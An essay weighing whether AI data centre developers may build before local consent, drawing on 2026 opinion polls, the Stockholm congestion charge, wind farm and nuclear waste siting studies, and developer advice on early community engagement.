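People who speak at hearings are a poor sample of the public. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston and matched people who spoke about new housing to the voter file. Homeowners were about 73 per cent of speakers but 46 per cent of voters, and three-quarters of speakers were over 50. About 63 per cent spoke against the housing and 15 per cent for it. Yet in 2010, 56 per cent of voters in the same places backed a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

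People who would gain from a project are often absent from public hearings. Future tenants don't know yet that they will live there, and someone who uses an AI model in another state has no reason to attend a county meeting. Letting a hearing veto a project can therefore give the decision to a small group with time to spare. On this view, a builder who goes ahead lets people who weren't at the hearing judge the result.

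People sometimes come to like what they opposed, and Stockholm's congestion charge is the usual example. The mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to charge drivers for entering the inner city, but the Green Party made a trial a condition of supporting the national government. In late 2005, a little over a third of residents supported a permanent charge. The trial ran from January to July 2006, and traffic into and out of the zone fell by about a fifth. Support reached about half during the trial and 53 per cent in a referendum that September. The charge returned in 2007, and by 2011 more than 70 per cent approved. Edinburgh held a referendum on a congestion charge in 2005 without a trial, and about 74 per cent voted against it.

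Stockholm's politicians broke a promise and acted against majority opinion, so the case does support acting before people agree. But it is a weak precedent for a data centre, because nobody can run a gigawatt campus for seven months and then remove it before asking the neighbours whether they want it. The city announced the trial, its dates and its prices, and promised a vote. The charge stopped on schedule, seven weeks before polling day, so a no vote would have left things as they were. Drivers who hated the charge had lost only a few months of tolls.

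The vote was also imperfect. The city had already paid for the cameras, so approving the charge cost less. Many commuters lived outside the city, where more than a dozen municipalities held their own votes and opposed the charge by roughly three to two, but the government introduced it anyway.

### What Americans say about data centres

Polls do not show a public much friendlier to data centres than the people at hearings, as they would if those hearings were as lopsided as Boston's housing hearings. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent opposed a local data centre in March 2026, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a local nuclear plant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition at 61 per cent in early summer. Four other polls also found either a majority opposed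 or more opponents than supporters: Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

| Poll (2026) | Oppose one locally | Support | Opponents' share of those who took a side |
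|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 25–26% | About 72% |
| National Security Institute, June | 65% | Under 20% | At least 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 57% | – | – |

The level of opposition a poll records depends heavily on the answers it offers. Gallup found 71 per cent opposed in March, while an Annenberg survey that ended the same month found 49 per cent. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose, which a quarter did in the summer, while only 3 per cent of Gallup's respondents gave no view. Changes within one pollster's series are a better guide. Annenberg's figure for opposition rose 12 points in four months, and Change Research found that local support fell from 51 per cent in March 2025 to about 25 per cent in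 April 2026.

*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the largest survey, in which the Pew Research Center polled 10,548 adults. The share who said data centres are mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 per cent in January to 49 per cent in the summer. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that six in ten would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, including 54 per cent of Republicans.

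The people who speak at a data centre hearing probably lean the same way as their neighbours. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 25.5 per cent of 1,000 adults said they would oppose a local project at a public meeting and 8.9 per cent said they would support one. Far fewer would actually attend, but that ratio of nearly three to one is close to Gallup's ratio of opponents to supporters. Even among heavy AI users, Annenberg found 60 per cent opposed to a local data centre, compared with 64 per cent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

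Many opponents have not heard much about data centres, though. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people claim to know a lot about them, and 12 per cent of Pew's respondents had never heard of them. Better information may not reduce opposition, even if an industry advocate would expect it to. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) reports that in January, 67 per cent of those who had heard a lot said data centres were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little. This may be because worried people read more about the subject.

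By contrast, after Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters in simple terms what a data centre does, 49 per cent favoured one in their community and 40 per cent did not. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, found in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) that opposition fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the project came with safety rules. Some opposition therefore seems conditional, and a builder who asked early could find out which conditions mattered.

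### The case against

A project can benefit the public overall and still take something from people without their consent. xAI's neighbours in Southaven breathe the exhaust whether or not Grok is useful. Economists often answer that the winners could compensate the losers, but when construction starts early, the losers have no chance to say beforehand what compensation they would accept.

The National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about 0.6 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt data centre costs, and many developers could afford it. But a $10,000 rebate would leave about half the objectors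 unpersuaded, and people living next to the site are likely to be among them.

Real offers may also work worse than hypothetical ones. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland, whether they would accept a nuclear waste store, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the question included a yearly payment, 24.6 per cent said yes. The payment probably made accepting the store seem like taking a bribe rather than doing a civic duty.

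Elected officials are supposed to consent on behalf of people who can't attend every meeting. They can't do that properly if they don't know the end user, the water demand or the tax terms, as when Tucson's leaders learned late about Project Blue. When officials do know the terms but have signed nondisclosure agreements, voters can't respond to those terms until after the vote. Kassir adds in the Caltech policy report *A Question of Fit* (2026) that a community's leverage drops sharply once a project has its approvals and the utility has agreed to serve it.

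Kassir also argues that secrecy has taught communities to distrust developers in general. If so, each builder who starts early makes communities more likely to distrust the next one, who may be open about its plans. Third Way's *What's in It for Me* (2026) fits this account. Most of the hundred swing voters it covers were open to new data centres if they believed that the promised benefits would arrive, but they didn't believe it.

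People may instead oppose data centres because of their views on AI. A University of Virginia experiment compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their merits but use a data centre to pass judgement on the AI industry. That may explain why opposition is high, but it doesn't easily explain why it rose, because Annenberg found views of AI unchanged over the months when local opposition jumped. Something about the buildings, the bills or the way companies were building changed. None of these surveys separates the effect of companies' secrecy from the effects of the buildings and the bills, so early commitment is a plausible but unproven cause of the distrust.

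### Does a fair process raise acceptance?

There is better evidence on wind farms than on data centres because researchers have studied people living near wind farms for decades. In 2016 a team including Jeremy Firestone and Ben Hoen surveyed 1,705 people living within eight kilometres of more than 600 American wind projects. About 8 per cent had a negative view of their local turbines. Among people who had known of the project before construction, those who thought the developer had been open, or that the community could influence the outcome, liked the project more, even after the researchers allowed for how the turbines looked and sounded.

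The survey is good evidence of a link between liking a wind farm and seeing its developer as open, but it doesn't show which leads to the other. People may remember the developer as open because they like the wind farm. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had moved away.

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran a series of experiments that varied how an authority reached a decision and whether participants got the result they wanted. Fair procedures made participants slightly more willing to accept the decision, but a favorable result mattered far more. The researchers concluded that governments can gain little acceptance through procedure alone. A fair hearing will therefore probably not turn a developer's opponents into supporters.

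A government that takes away the power to refuse a project may still lose votes over it. Ontario's Green Energy Act of 2009 removed municipalities' authority over wind farms. Leah Stokes (2016) compared voting districts near proposed or built turbines with others and found that the governing party lost 4 to 10 per cent of the vote within about three kilometres. Her method measures the reaction to turbines, so it can't show how much smaller the loss would have been if towns had been asked. In 2018 a new government cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts, and workers later dismantled a partly built wind farm.

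Communities that can veto a nuclear waste repository sometimes accept one. Finnish law lets a municipality refuse, but Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept a repository, and the Finnish parliament approved it the next year by 159 votes to 3. In the United States, by contrast, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 as the only site to study and overrode the governor's objection in 2002. That repository has never opened, despite about $15 billion of spending. Eurajoki already had a nuclear plant and the jobs that came with it, which made it easier to accept the repository, but Nevada's experience is still evidence against the idea that overriding a state saves time.

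Gaining acceptance isn't the only reason to ask the public. A fair process can also end in a justified refusal, and an experiment that measures only acceptance will count that as a failure.

### National competition and who may invoke it

The most serious reason for not waiting is that delay would harm the country. Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports data centre construction, compares AI's need for data centres to the car's need for highways and argues that no country can lead in AI while blocking them. PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* reports that President Trump sees them as critical to winning an AI race with China. An institute at the University of Virginia says that national security will depend on them.

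If every town can refuse a building and each would rather it went to a neighboring town, the country could end up without something most people want. That is the case for letting a state or Congress overrule a town.

The national security argument for building quickly doesn't entitle the builder to decide alone. That argument concerns total capacity, while a fight in Mason County or Trenton is about one site, and by SemiAnalysis's count local moratoria will delay little of the total. Competition doesn't justify secrecy towards neighbours either, since a rival government can use satellites to watch the land being cleared, much as Epoch AI does. A company that profits from building quickly is also a poor judge of how quickly the nation needs to build.

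*How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria and should use them quickly. Any such power would have to come from the Constitution or an existing statute. Even if it exists, using it would settle the question without a public vote in Congress, where the states that host data centres and those that only use them are both represented. States could also make the choice, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to override towns as some did for housing, because data centres are so unpopular. Texas, which is usually friendly to business, imposed its own moratorium in August.

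Voters do not seem persuaded that the AI race settles whether to build more data centres. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 54 per cent of registered voters said that more data centres were not worth the strain on local services, while 29 per cent called them important for national security and competing with China. Trump's voters split 44 to 41 against. Part of the sample came from an opt-in online panel, and the question made respondents choose between local services and national security, though they may value both. Escalent, a market research firm, found that 58 per cent called American competitiveness in AI extremely or very important, but that this support did not extend to having a data centre nearby. In Germany, *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports that reminding people about digital sovereignty raised support only marginally,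 though they strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones.

Opinion on the national goal itself is divided. In ITIF's own poll, 31 per cent of respondents favoured building more data centres to train AI anywhere in America, and 33 per cent opposed it. So the problem isn't simply that towns are blocking what the nation has chosen.

Styf's *Voters want local governments to have most say on data center projects* reports that 50 per cent of respondents wanted local government to decide, 21 per cent the state, 11 per cent the federal government and 7 per cent the companies. Napolitan's respondents, asked about regulation and licensing, leaned more towards states, but only 25 per cent wanted federal decisions. Popular preference doesn't settle who ought to decide, especially when one town's refusal harms people elsewhere. But a government that claims a national emergency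 should have to make its case before construction, to a body that can reject the project.

### Developers who want to engage earlier

Some people in the industry now argue that starting before opposition forms is bad business. *Speed to Compute* (2026), by FTI Consulting, a firm that advises developers, says that a developer's instinct is often to "outrun opposition", though it names no project where anyone chose this strategy. It recommends studying the community before buying land, using complaints to shape the design, and withholding money until the project has a record of engagement. It also warns that building modules in distant factories can lose a developer the support of local construction unions, often its most credible allies.

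Kambhammettu, writing from inside Amazon's Gilroy project, similarly advises builders to start outreach before formal hearings, explain water and power use, and pay for fire department equipment if necessary. He adds that some fully approved Californian projects still faced long delays from appeals, union opposition and changes to utility plans, so approval protects a builder less than it seems to.

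FTI estimates that a 12-to-18-month delay on a billion-dollar build costs $70 million to $105 million. This is 7 per cent a year on the whole billion, which is reasonable for a finished building standing idle but too high for a project still waiting for permits, when the developer has spent only a fraction of the money. A developer that takes six more months to consult before buying land loses much less than FTI estimates, unless it also loses its place in the queue for power.

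Neither Kambhammettu nor FTI provides evidence that earlier engagement changes outcomes. Kambhammettu says projects that handle opposition well often started talking sooner, but he gives no count, and FTI offers no comparison. DBT Data's success with openness is a single case. Developers who engage early may also have better sites and more patient investors, which could explain their results.

A company with a dozen similar sites could test how early announcement affects its projects. It could announce half of the sites, chosen at random, before signing for the land and the rest afterward, then compare how many projects it finished in each group, how long they took and how many it abandoned. It would probably pay more for some parcels. Some of the towns told early would say no while the company could still leave, and its response would show whether it was engaging people or only briefing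 them.
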